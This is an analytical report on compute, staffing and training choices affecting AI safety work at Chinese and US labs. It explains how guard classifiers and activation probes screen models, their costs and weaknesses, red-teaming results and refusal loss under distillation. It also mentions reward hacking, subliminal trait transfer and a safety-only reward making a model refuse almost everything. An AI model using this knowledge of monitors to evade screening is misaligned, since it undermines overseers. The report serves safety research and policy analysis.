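Anthropic has published the clearest figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of its compute among the things it wants the public to be able to track. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. However, a single week is weak evidence about the rest of the year, and Anthropic chose what to count.

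Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, that would be roughly $360 million for the half-year. The two categories may not match exactly, but $360 million is so much more than standard tests cost that most of it probably paid for research and training.

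In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gives no figure for safety spending and acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI has said that its new safety monitoring, a different kind of work, adds about 20 percent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

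Anthropic also rations its chips. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that it treats compute as one resource shared by all its work. Its 6 percent therefore did not come from spare chips. Like Moonshot, Anthropic could have used that compute to serve more customers, although it has far more compute than Moonshot.

None of the four Chinese labs appears to publish a comparable breakdown. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 4 and 25 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The group used DeepSeek's public service and said the company gave it no funding, free computing or non-public access. DeepSeek can run an unreleased model on its own servers, so it should have had the resources for tests that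 an outside group finished in three weeks.

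## Screening prompts and answers while the model is in use

A developer runs its pre-release tests a limited number of times, but screening takes compute every time someone uses the model. Screening also needs the kind of chips used to serve customers, which Moonshot ran short of in July 2026 when it stopped taking new subscriptions. If a chip shortage directly weakens any routine safeguard, screening is a likely candidate.

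### How a guard classifier works

A guard classifier is usually a language model retrained to label text instead of replying to it. The provider sends the user's prompt to the guard, which returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe," and often a category such as violence. The provider can hold the prompt until the label arrives, or let the main model start at once, which saves time but wastes some computing if the guard flags the prompt.

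If the prompt passes, the provider streams the main model's answer to the user as the model writes it. The guard checks the answer during streaming, either token by token or in small batches. Providers screen answers as well as prompts because a prompt that looks harmless can still lead to a harmful answer.

The guard outputs a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which its software acts. The software can block the answer or escalate the conversation to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more misuse but interrupts more innocent users. Escalation eases this trade-off because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check.

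The provider also logs the result and the account. Staff can use the logs to find people who repeatedly make the same kind of request, and the flagged conversations can help train the next guard. Logging takes storage and staff time but very little chip time.

### Probes that use the model's own activations

A separate guard model has to process all the text again. An activation probe avoids this by using the activations, the long lists of numbers that the main model produces internally as it processes each token. In its simplest form, a probe calculates

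score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the developer has fitted to labelled examples, and b is a constant. A higher score means that the conversation looks more like the harmful examples. The main model has to calculate x anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the list.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. It estimates that a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

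They also tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe performed almost as well as a guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Google DeepMind found similar savings when screening for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that monitoring every conversation with an equally capable model could double the cost of the service. Their best probes were about as accurate as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which probes outperformed both smaller guard models and larger language models used as monitors.

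Probes have weaknesses that more chips alone would not fix. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, and that training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources. Their new probe designs handled long prompts better but did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google still considered probes useful enough to deploy in Gemini.

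A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer needs a new one for each major release, whereas a separate guard can screen any model. Anyone who serves a model on their own machines has access to its activations, so all four Chinese labs could use probes on their own services. They would need good examples of misuse and engineers who know how to build probes, but very few extra serving chips.

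### A cost formula

The rule of about 2 operations per active parameter for each token also gives the cost of a guard. If the guard has G active parameters and the main model has M, then

added compute per screened token ≈ 2G / 2M = G / M.

Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so a guard model with 4 billion would add 12.5 percent to the compute needed. If the provider can't get more chips, it would be able to serve about 11 percent fewer users (1 / 1.125 ≈ 0.89).

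A two-stage design costs much less. Suppose a guard with 0.6 billion parameters screens everything and sends the most suspicious 5 percent to a guard with 8 billion. The added compute is

0.6 / 32 + 0.05 × 8 / 32 ≈ 3.1 percent.

| Design, for a main model with 32 billion active parameters | Added compute | Fewer users on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6-billion guard on everything | 1.9% | 1.8% |
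| 4-billion guard on everything | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 8-billion guard on everything | 25% | 20% |
| 0.6-billion guard on everything, 8-billion guard on 5% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 32-billion guard on everything | 100% | 50% |

A 4-billion-parameter guard would add only 4 percent to the compute needed to serve a model with 100 billion active parameters, but it takes up a larger share of serving compute at Chinese labs that keep active parameters low.

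The formula counts operations, but the same number of operations can take very different amounts of chip time. A guard can process a finished prompt all at once, which uses the chip more fully than writing an answer does, so the formula may overstate the chip time a guard needs. Blocking a prompt early also saves the compute the main model would have used to answer it.

The formula underestimates the compute a guard needs if it processes the same text repeatedly. A guard that checks a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, processes 16,896 tokens in total, or 16.5 times the length of the answer. For the 4-billion-parameter guard, this raises the overhead on the answer from 12.5 percent to more than 200 percent. A guard can avoid most of this extra computation by storing and reusing its earlier work.

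Screening imposes several other burdens not counted here. A guard model may have to process long instructions and write out its verdict. Its weights take up memory on the chips, and the provider needs spare capacity for busy hours. Users may wait longer for answers. False alarms drive some customers away, and reviewers have to deal with the conversations the software cannot settle.

### What Anthropic measured

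The best measurements come from Anthropic, which has built several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters trained on artificial examples written to fit a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers as they streamed. It added 23 percent to the compute needed and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues write that the added compute and refusals limited how practical the system was to deploy. The Chinese startups would have found that much extra compute even harder to accept.

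Anthropic's next design replaced the prompt classifier with one that judges each answer together with its prompt. It used 50 percent more compute than the previous system, but red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. Anthropic then updated this classifier and put another, about a third of its size, in front of it. The smaller classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to the larger one.

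This two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the compute-heavy design. Much of the saving came from better engineering, since the updated larger classifier already used about three times less compute on its own.

The 2026 production system uses a probe to screen all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of it to a guard built on Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores. The new system needs 3.5 percent of the compute that the older prompt-and-answer system used. If the older system still added 23 percent to serving compute, the new one adds about 0.8 percent. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had changed its classifiers since it measured the 23 percent.

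Anthropic ran the new system in the background on real traffic in December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to defeat it. They found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. Anthropic measured these results itself. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower range than most commercial guards.

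A chip shortage would therefore be a weak reason for a Chinese lab to skip this kind of screening in 2026, though it was a better one in early 2025. A lab that copied Anthropic's published methods would still need skilled people to write rules, produce training examples and spend hundreds of hours red-teaming.

### Alibaba's Qwen3Guard

Alibaba has released guard models that its competitors can use instead of training their own. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that cover 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the standard version on more than 1.19 million examples and published all the models under a licence that permits commercial use.

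Each size comes in two variants. The standard variant, Qwen3Guard-Gen, writes out its verdict on a prompt or a completed answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token as the main model produces it, without reprocessing the earlier text. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it. "Controversial" is a middle label for content that some services would allow and others would not. The provider treats such content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

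The Qwen team scored the guards with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful text a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The largest standard guard averaged 90.0 on English prompts and 83.9 on English answers. The smallest averaged 88.1 and 82.0, higher than the averages of every rival guard in the comparison.

These averages somewhat overstate the performance a provider would get, because the team counted the better mode on each test set, while a provider has to choose one without knowing what its users will ask. The gap between the sizes was also larger in Chinese, about four points for prompts.

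Streaming reduced the scores by about two points on average. In 86 percent of test answers, the first token the guard flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer was harder to screen. When the samples included reasoning, the guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time.

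For a lab with a model like Kimi K2, switching from the 8-billion-parameter guard to the 0.6-billion one would cut the compute overhead from 25 percent to 1.9 percent and lower the English F1 score by about two points. A lab short of chips could therefore keep most of the protection while using a small fraction of the compute.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle to screening than a shortage of chips. *PGuard* (2026) compares guards on test sets of mostly harmless requests, and its scores appear to be false-alarm rates. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the standard 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 13 percent of prompts and the streaming version about 10 percent. Few services could accept blocking that many requests. Anthropic set the thresholds of its experimental classifiers so that they refused only 0.1 percent of WildChat, but it was screening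 for content about a few kinds of weapons, while Qwen3Guard also flags sexual content, insults and copyright violations.

A guard can also help with training. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to reward a small model, Qwen3-4B, for safe answers. When they rewarded safety alone, the model refused almost everything. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of safe answers in the model's ordinary mode rose from 65 to 98 percent, as measured by a separate guard, and refusals fell from 13 to 5 percent. Measured by a stricter judge, the share of safe answers rose from 48 to 87 percent.

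Alibaba has published more about its guards than the three startups have, which fits the idea that a better-supplied lab does more safety work. But the release does not show whether Alibaba uses them to screen its own Qwen service, or how much of the traffic it screens.

### DeepSeek's risk-control system

DeepSeek described its screening in the safety report that accompanied its *Nature* paper on R1. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models.

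After each round of conversation, DeepSeek's software compared the user's query with a list of keywords common in risky subjects. If it found a match, it sent the conversation to V3, another DeepSeek model, with a prompt containing 11 safety standards. V3 wrote an analysis and listed any standards that the answer broke. The software then decided whether to retract the conversation. Because this check came after the answer, a user could have seen harmful text before it disappeared.

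DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 questions about risky subjects, using GPT-4o as the judge. The system reduced the share of R1's answers that were unsafe from 25.2 to 8.5 percent, close to the 9.0 percent for OpenAI's o1. The share of questions that R1 or the system refused to answer rose from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from refusals.

R1's safety score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 35.0 without the system to 89.3 with it. DeepSeek attributed the lower score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

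A provider can limit the cost of using a large model as a reviewer by sending it only selected conversations, as DeepSeek did with V3. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so the two models needed about the same compute per token. Reviewing every conversation with V3 could have doubled the cost of serving R1. If the keyword list selected 5 percent of conversations, reviewing them would have added only about 5 percent, plus the cost of processing the review instructions. The weakness of this design is that V3 never reviewed harmful conversations that the keyword list missed.

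DeepSeek wrote that it chose V3 for screening to balance effectiveness and efficiency, so cost influenced the design. That account dates from the R1 period, and DeepSeek may screen its newer models differently.

### What Moonshot changed in October 2026

Moonshot reduced the risk of cyber misuse by changing what its model learned. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It preserved the model's general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company had found cyber-related material mixed into the data for mid-training, a stage between initial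 training and final adjustments.

K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the changes. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the changes only reduced the gain in hacking ability.

This approach uses no extra compute each time someone uses the model, which suits a company short of serving chips. It did take some training compute, because Moonshot needed a second version of the model for comparison. Moonshot also had reasons to choose it that were unrelated to chips. The company planned to release the weights by 4 November, and a filter on its own servers would not have covered copies run elsewhere. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

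Neither account of Moonshot's curbs mentions a new filter on the company's own service. On the same day, Moonshot launched a version of K3.1 Pro that runs at two to three times the standard speed. Faster service often takes more chip time per answer, so Moonshot probably had some serving capacity it could use to improve the product.

### Political filters and the choice of target

Chinese law already requires public AI services to filter prohibited content, including political content. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) says the country imposes extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI. One argument is that companies with the resources to screen every conversation for political content could also screen for help with biological weapons or hacking, and that their failure to do so reflects their priorities.

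The argument is strong on compute, because once a guard processes every token, adding another category to its output takes almost no extra computation. In Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, a small final layer assigns the categories after the rest of the model has processed the text.

Qwen3Guard's results also show how much a guard's performance depends on what it is trained to detect. One of its nine categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics," which the Qwen team defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese political test, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 88.6 for prompts, while the best rival guard scored 48.3. Its lead was much smaller on other Chinese prompts. The rivals came mostly from American developers who had not trained them to detect politically sensitive content.

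The guard puts weapons under violence and hacking under non-violent illegal acts, with no separate category for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's 11 standards likewise put dangerous biochemicals and cybercrime in a broad rule on illegal activity. Chinese labs thus had some screening for severe misuse, but it was much less specialised than Anthropic's.

Screening for a new target could still take more resources than the argument suggests. Distinguishing a student's chemistry question from a weapons question may take a larger guard model than recognising a banned political topic. If so, a lab would need a second stage for technical subjects, which would add a few percent in the two-stage example. The lab would also need experts to write examples and check borderline cases. The law requires political screening, so the company must fund that first, and a compute shortage could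 in principle lead it to drop a voluntary second stage.

Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. The finding shows that the gap worries people inside China too, though it does not identify the cause. Since screening adds a few percent to the compute needed to run a model, developers' choice of what to screen for seems a better explanation than a shortage of chips.

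### Whether labs have cut screening to save chips

No public evidence shows that a Chinese lab dropped or reduced its safety screening to save serving compute. DeepSeek's keyword list is the closest example, because it spared the company from using a large model to review every conversation. But companies with many more chips also normally start with a screening stage that uses little compute. Anthropic and Google do this, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first identifies conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology.

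Better evidence would be an internal decision to raise a guard's threshold during a rush of customers, or refusal rates that fell at busy times and then recovered. Moonshot's July rush would have been a good time to look for such a change, but no public record shows whether the company altered its screening.

A lab under that kind of pressure would have little reason to remove its guard model completely. By the formula, a service like Kimi K2's could handle about 10 percent more users if it replaced a 4-billion-parameter guard with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Removing the smaller guard as well would add only about 2 percent more.

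## Small teams and scarce safety specialists

Labs need specialists as well as chips to test and screen a model. Someone has to write the test questions, judge how dangerous the answers are, and persuade the company to act on a bad result. US export controls don't limit how many such people a Chinese lab can hire. If a lack of staff explains weak safety work, the chip shortage may have little to do with it.

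### DeepSeek's growth and hiring

DeepSeek does not disclose how many people it employs. Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación* (2026) cites press reports of fewer than 200 employees in 2025. *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts the core team at about 150 in early 2025 and, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, the whole company at more than 300 by the release of V4 in 2026. DeepSeek therefore grew considerably while it was short of chips.

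In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double the staff in every department. The roles included software development, core AI research and product management, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). DeepSeek also sought people with experience in law, medicine and linguistics. Dinheiro Vivo, in *Chinesa DeepSeek prepara vaga de contratações em disputa por talento na IA*, interpreted this as a move towards industry-specific applications. A doctor hired to improve a chatbot's medical answers might also be able to help with biological misuse tests, though that is a different job. None of the roles named in these reports is a safety post, but the reports name only some of the 33 job categories.

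DeepSeek opened about 150 more positions in September, all in engineering. The expansion continued into late October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). Some of the new staff could help with testing. Cui Tianyi, who heads the company's Harness team, said evaluation tasks become much more complex as they grow. An engineer could build a system that runs thousands of tests, but would still need a chemist to identify a dangerous answer.

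Job titles are an imperfect guide to how much safety work a lab does, because the engineers who train a model can also do safety work. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. Reward hacking also makes an agent less useful, so a lab has a commercial reason to reduce it.

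Safety staff may also work outside the AI lab. Chinese developers have mostly handled safety and alignment within company-wide compliance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. A count of the Qwen team could therefore miss people elsewhere in Alibaba who test or screen its models. AI Safety in China summarised a report Alibaba published in 2025 on its alignment, red-teaming and content screening. A startup such as Moonshot has no large parent company to provide compliance staff.

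### The minimum team

Even a small lab needs a minimum number of people to test for severe misuse. The tests require expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a specialist in one field may be unable to judge results in another. A biologist, for example, may not be able to tell whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work. Evaluation engineers have to build the test environments and check whether a failure comes from the model or from their own software. Someone also needs the authority to delay a release when the results are bad.

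Suppose a safety team needs at least 12 people: two biologists, two chemists, three cyber specialists, four evaluation engineers and a manager who can delay a release. These numbers are invented, but they show how the burden depends on the size of the lab. At a lab with N employees, the team would be 12 / N of the staff.

| Employees | Share needed for a team of 12 | Safety staff if the share were 0.4% |
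|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| 300 | 4.0% | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.4% | 12 |

The 200-person lab has to assign 15 times as large a share of its staff as the 3,000-person lab to run the same tests. If it assigned only 0.4 percent of its staff to safety, as the larger lab does, it would have less than one full-time employee to run all the tests.

Some safety work grows with the company, since more products and users mean more to test and monitor. If that work takes another 2 percent of staff at both labs, the totals are 8 percent at the smaller lab and 2.4 percent at the larger one. The smaller lab's share is then a little over three times the larger lab's, down from 15 times.

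This argument has become less convincing for DeepSeek as the company has grown. The team of 12 would have been 8 percent of a staff of 150 and would be 4 percent of 300. If DeepSeek filled all 150 of its September vacancies without losing anyone, the share would fall to about 2.7 percent.

DeepSeek could also afford the team, if it wanted the specialists and could find them. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, the team would cost $3.6 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. Guo Daya, a key contributor to R1, left for ByteDance on a package reportedly worth close to $14 million a year, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. That is almost four times the team's annual cost.

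A small lab could also get by with fewer than 12 people working on safety. It could hire a biologist for a few weeks before each release or use tests that others have written. An outside safety group such as Fangcun AI, which tested a DeepSeek model in October, could do more of the work. But the lab would still need its own staff to give outsiders access before launch, understand their results and fix the model.

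Small companies elsewhere have to make similar choices. Mistral, a French startup not subject to the US chip controls on China, ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The ranking alone cannot show whether a lack of staff was the reason.

### Adapting models to Chinese chips

The controls do take up engineers' time when labs adapt their models to Chinese chips. Graylin and colleagues count this time as a loss caused by the chip shortage, in addition to the lost computing power.

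Most AI developers write software for Nvidia chips, which use Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. Huawei's Ascend chips need different software. To move a model to Ascend, engineers have to rewrite or replace the small programs that do the heaviest arithmetic, then check that the model still gives the same results. They also have to adjust how the chips share data and find out why long runs fail. Engineers have to repeat some of this work for each new model or generation of chip.

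The move can take a small company a lot of time. If 20 engineers spend six months on it, they use 10 person-years, nearly as much as the hypothetical 12-person safety team would work in a year. But little of that time would otherwise go to safety, because the engineers who speed up arithmetic on an Ascend chip are mostly not the people who would test whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Evaluation engineering and safety training overlap more than other safety work with adapting models to Huawei chips, because they also need people who know how to run the lab's models. A lab might move these people to the Huawei project, or delays in the project might leave less time for tests before launch. Changing chips could also require more testing, because the adapted model may behave slightly differently.

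Graylin and colleagues do not say that the engineering time is taken from safety work. That conclusion would need evidence that a lab moved safety staff to a chip project, or cancelled tests because the engineers who ran them were working on one. A statement that engineers are overworked would not be enough, because the lab might have used any spare time to build a better model.

The burden of chip work also differs between labs. DeepSeek released a version of V4 optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. Graylin and colleagues expect Moonshot to keep training its flagship models on Nvidia hardware if it can get enough, partly because its researchers are more productive with Nvidia's software. If chip work takes people away from safety, the effect should be larger at DeepSeek and Z.ai than at Moonshot.

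Part of this labour would probably remain without the US controls, since Beijing wants its technology companies to use domestic chips anyway.

### ByteDance's two departments

ByteDance created two departments with safety duties in 2026, and they do quite different work. In August it reportedly formed a department for AI data and safety at the same level as its AI research unit Seed and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. TechNode reported that the department grew out of a global data team set up in 2023. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, leads the department.

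Most of the work TechNode describes is data production. The staff find, generate and clean data for ByteDance's models, set data standards and check quality. Good data can make a model safer, but a large headcount in this department would be weak evidence that many people test for dangerous behaviour.

The older data team had some safety work. The recruitment site Outscal listed an advert for a *Model Safety Analyst* in ByteDance's "LLM Global Data Team." The analyst would design safety evaluations, look for weaknesses in existing tests and analyse the results.

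Seed's own department, announced in October, has a much clearer safety role. It covers the safety of AI agents and the risk that advanced models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). Its staff will also write rules for model behaviour, train models to follow them and monitor risks. The Shanghai newspaper The Paper called Seed the first Chinese frontier lab with a separate department of this kind.

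Lianhe Zaobao reported that the department's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. This should make it easier to raise a problem before a release, but it doesn't give the department the power to stop the release. Part of the change is a reorganisation, since Seed is moving its existing Responsible AI team and some staff who worked on chat models into the department.

Seed is also recruiting 10 researchers for the department in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. For comparison, it had nearly 100 open positions in the United States alone earlier in 2026, according to The Business Times' *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*. The 10 posts are in addition to the staff Seed is transferring, so they do not show the department's full size.

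ByteDance can afford more than the startups. A headhunter quoted in The New Indian Express' *TikTok creator ByteDance goes 'all-in on AI' with chatbot, video generator* said the company had the biggest AI team in Chinese technology and sometimes paid two or three times the market salary. ByteDance was also Nvidia's largest Chinese customer in 2024. It was the first to set up such a department, which fits the scarcity claim. But ByteDance was already rich in 2024 and waited until late 2026, when its models were more capable and AI agents were attracting more scrutiny. Its resources may have made the department possible without being the reason for it.

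ByteDance's Seed promised its new safety team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed made the promise in a recruitment post and did not specify an amount. Still, the offer suggests that compute helps attract safety researchers, who may need it for experiments. DeepSeek or Moonshot might struggle to match such an offer, so a chip shortage could make hiring harder even for a company with plenty of money.

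### Where the specialists work

China has a substantial group of safety researchers, but many work outside the companies that build the leading models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups, mostly in universities, each with at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more papers on the safety of advanced AI. Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 such papers a month, up from about six a month over the previous seven months.

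Eight of the groups had leading researchers with major academic honours. They included two groups at Tsinghua University and others at Fudan University, Peking University, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. None of the eight belonged to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, although Z.ai began at Tsinghua and may find it easier to recruit there. The list is more than two years old, and counting papers favours universities over companies that keep their tests private.

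Safety teams also have to compete with the rest of the AI industry for researchers. In *Research Scientist*, an advert for Seed's Responsible AI team, ByteDance asked for experience in language-model research and familiarity with large-scale training. Someone with that background could build more capable models instead. Biologists and chemists come from a different labour market, and a lab may have to teach them how to test a model.

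The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has trained large models and built tools to test them. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks. The laboratory also published SALAD-Bench, a safety test with more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and malware. A startup that uses tests like these needs fewer people to write tests, but it still needs experts to judge answers that don't fit the scoring rules.

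Graylin and colleagues argue that building advanced models teaches a lab skills that outside testers find hard to acquire, because a full evaluation can require access to a model's training versions and internal activations. DeepSeek and the other labs have that access to their own models and already employ engineers who understand them. They are therefore more likely to be short of specialists in biology, chemistry and security than of engineers to work on evaluations.

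The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI jointly published test results for advanced models and a plan for managing severe risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Their cooperation shows one way to pool scarce expertise. The China AI Safety and Development Association also brings several institutions together. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins. The state evaluators have a separate role under Chinese regulation.

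Funding affects where these specialists work. Chinese experts were already discussing minimum funding levels for AI safety research in 2024. With public money, a university group or the Shanghai laboratory can develop tests that every company can use and train people whom the companies might later hire. But if DeepSeek wanted a biologist on staff before a launch, it would have to pay for one itself.

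## How distillation and cheaper training affect a model's safety

A lab that is short of chips can also save compute on training. One way is distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student gains skills that would take far more compute to develop on its own, but it does not necessarily gain the teacher's safeguards. If scarcity pushes labs towards distillation and other training methods that use less compute, their models could become less safe even if the labs run every test they planned.

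### Where refusals get lost

The lab first writes a large set of prompts and records the teacher model's answers, including the teacher's reasoning if it is visible. These records contain refusals only if some prompts ask for things the teacher refuses, and a lab that wants a model that is better at programming will mostly ask about programming. If the teacher's provider runs a guard classifier, the lab may get an error message instead of a refusal written by the teacher.

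Next, the lab filters the answers. For mathematics and code, software can check each answer and discard the wrong ones. This also removes refusals, because they contain no solution.

The student then trains on what is left. For each example, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens).

Distillation trains the student model to give a high probability to the words the teacher wrote. This objective does not itself favour refusing, so the student learns to refuse only from examples of refusals. If 200 of 100,000 examples are refusals, the other 99,800 teach the student to comply. A student that could already refuse may do so less often after this training. Researchers had seen ordinary fine-tuning reduce refusals in this way before reasoning models appeared.

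Many labs add reinforcement learning. If it rewards only correct answers, the model gets no reward for refusing a dangerous request. The lab can finish with safety training, which can restore refusals that the earlier steps weakened and add those that they failed to copy.

DeepSeek uses distillation as the last stage of its own training process, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model first learns from examples and then from reinforcement learning. In the final stage, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Refusals the model learned earlier could be lost in this stage, so the choice of teachers and prompts matters for safety as well as skill.

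### Safety before and after distillation

DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six of these distilled models on two Chinese-language safety tasks and compared them with the models they started from. The researchers then gave the distilled models extra safety training and tested them again.

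| Average of six models | Harmful responses | Three other safety measures (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 5.58% | 76.17%, 60.65%, 55.58% |
| After distillation | 3.13% | 74.00%, 59.36%, 50.65% |
| After extra safety training | 1.55% | 83.12%, 66.92%, 65.88% |

Distillation made the models give harmful responses less often, but they scored 1.3 to 4.9 points worse on the three other measures. After the extra training, they did better than the original models on all four, with no significant loss of reasoning ability. The same team designed the training and reported the results, so an independent test might show a smaller gain. Still, other researchers were able to find room for improvement that DeepSeek had left.

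A model fine-tuned on a teacher model's safe answers can still be unsafe, because it can learn risky patterns from the reasoning that precedes them. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned several models on safe responses from R1, including a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen model still produced harmful answers afterwards. The researchers found five risky patterns in R1's reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning did not identify the danger. In other cases it identified the harm but wavered or went into problematic detail before reaching a safe answer. Even mild wavering seemed to account for much of the remaining harm.

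The researchers considered it prohibitively expensive to remove every example with a risky pattern, because only 6.6 percent of the data would have remained. They recommended preventing the patterns while collecting the teacher's answers. But a frontier lab could afford to discard that much data. It would need about 15,200 raw examples to end up with 1,000 clean ones. If each had 2,000 tokens, generating them would cost about $105 at the DeepSeek V4 Pro price used earlier.

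In a third experiment, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher model's answers to make them resist jailbreaks, but jailbreaks succeeded more often afterwards. When the researchers trained on plain refusals alone, the jailbreak success rate fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B, but still rose by 7 points for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model. All three models also became worse at school mathematics with either set of training data.

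The researchers concluded that better-chosen data could fix the safety problem but not the loss of reasoning. The tests on DeepSeek's distilled models found no loss of reasoning, so the trade-off may depend on the training method. In both cases the choice of examples had a large effect, and making that choice takes mostly skilled work rather than chips.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

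A student can also pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's answers, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then ask it to continue sequences of numbers and train a student on the results. When asked about animals, the student favours cats more than it did before, although the training data never mentioned cats.

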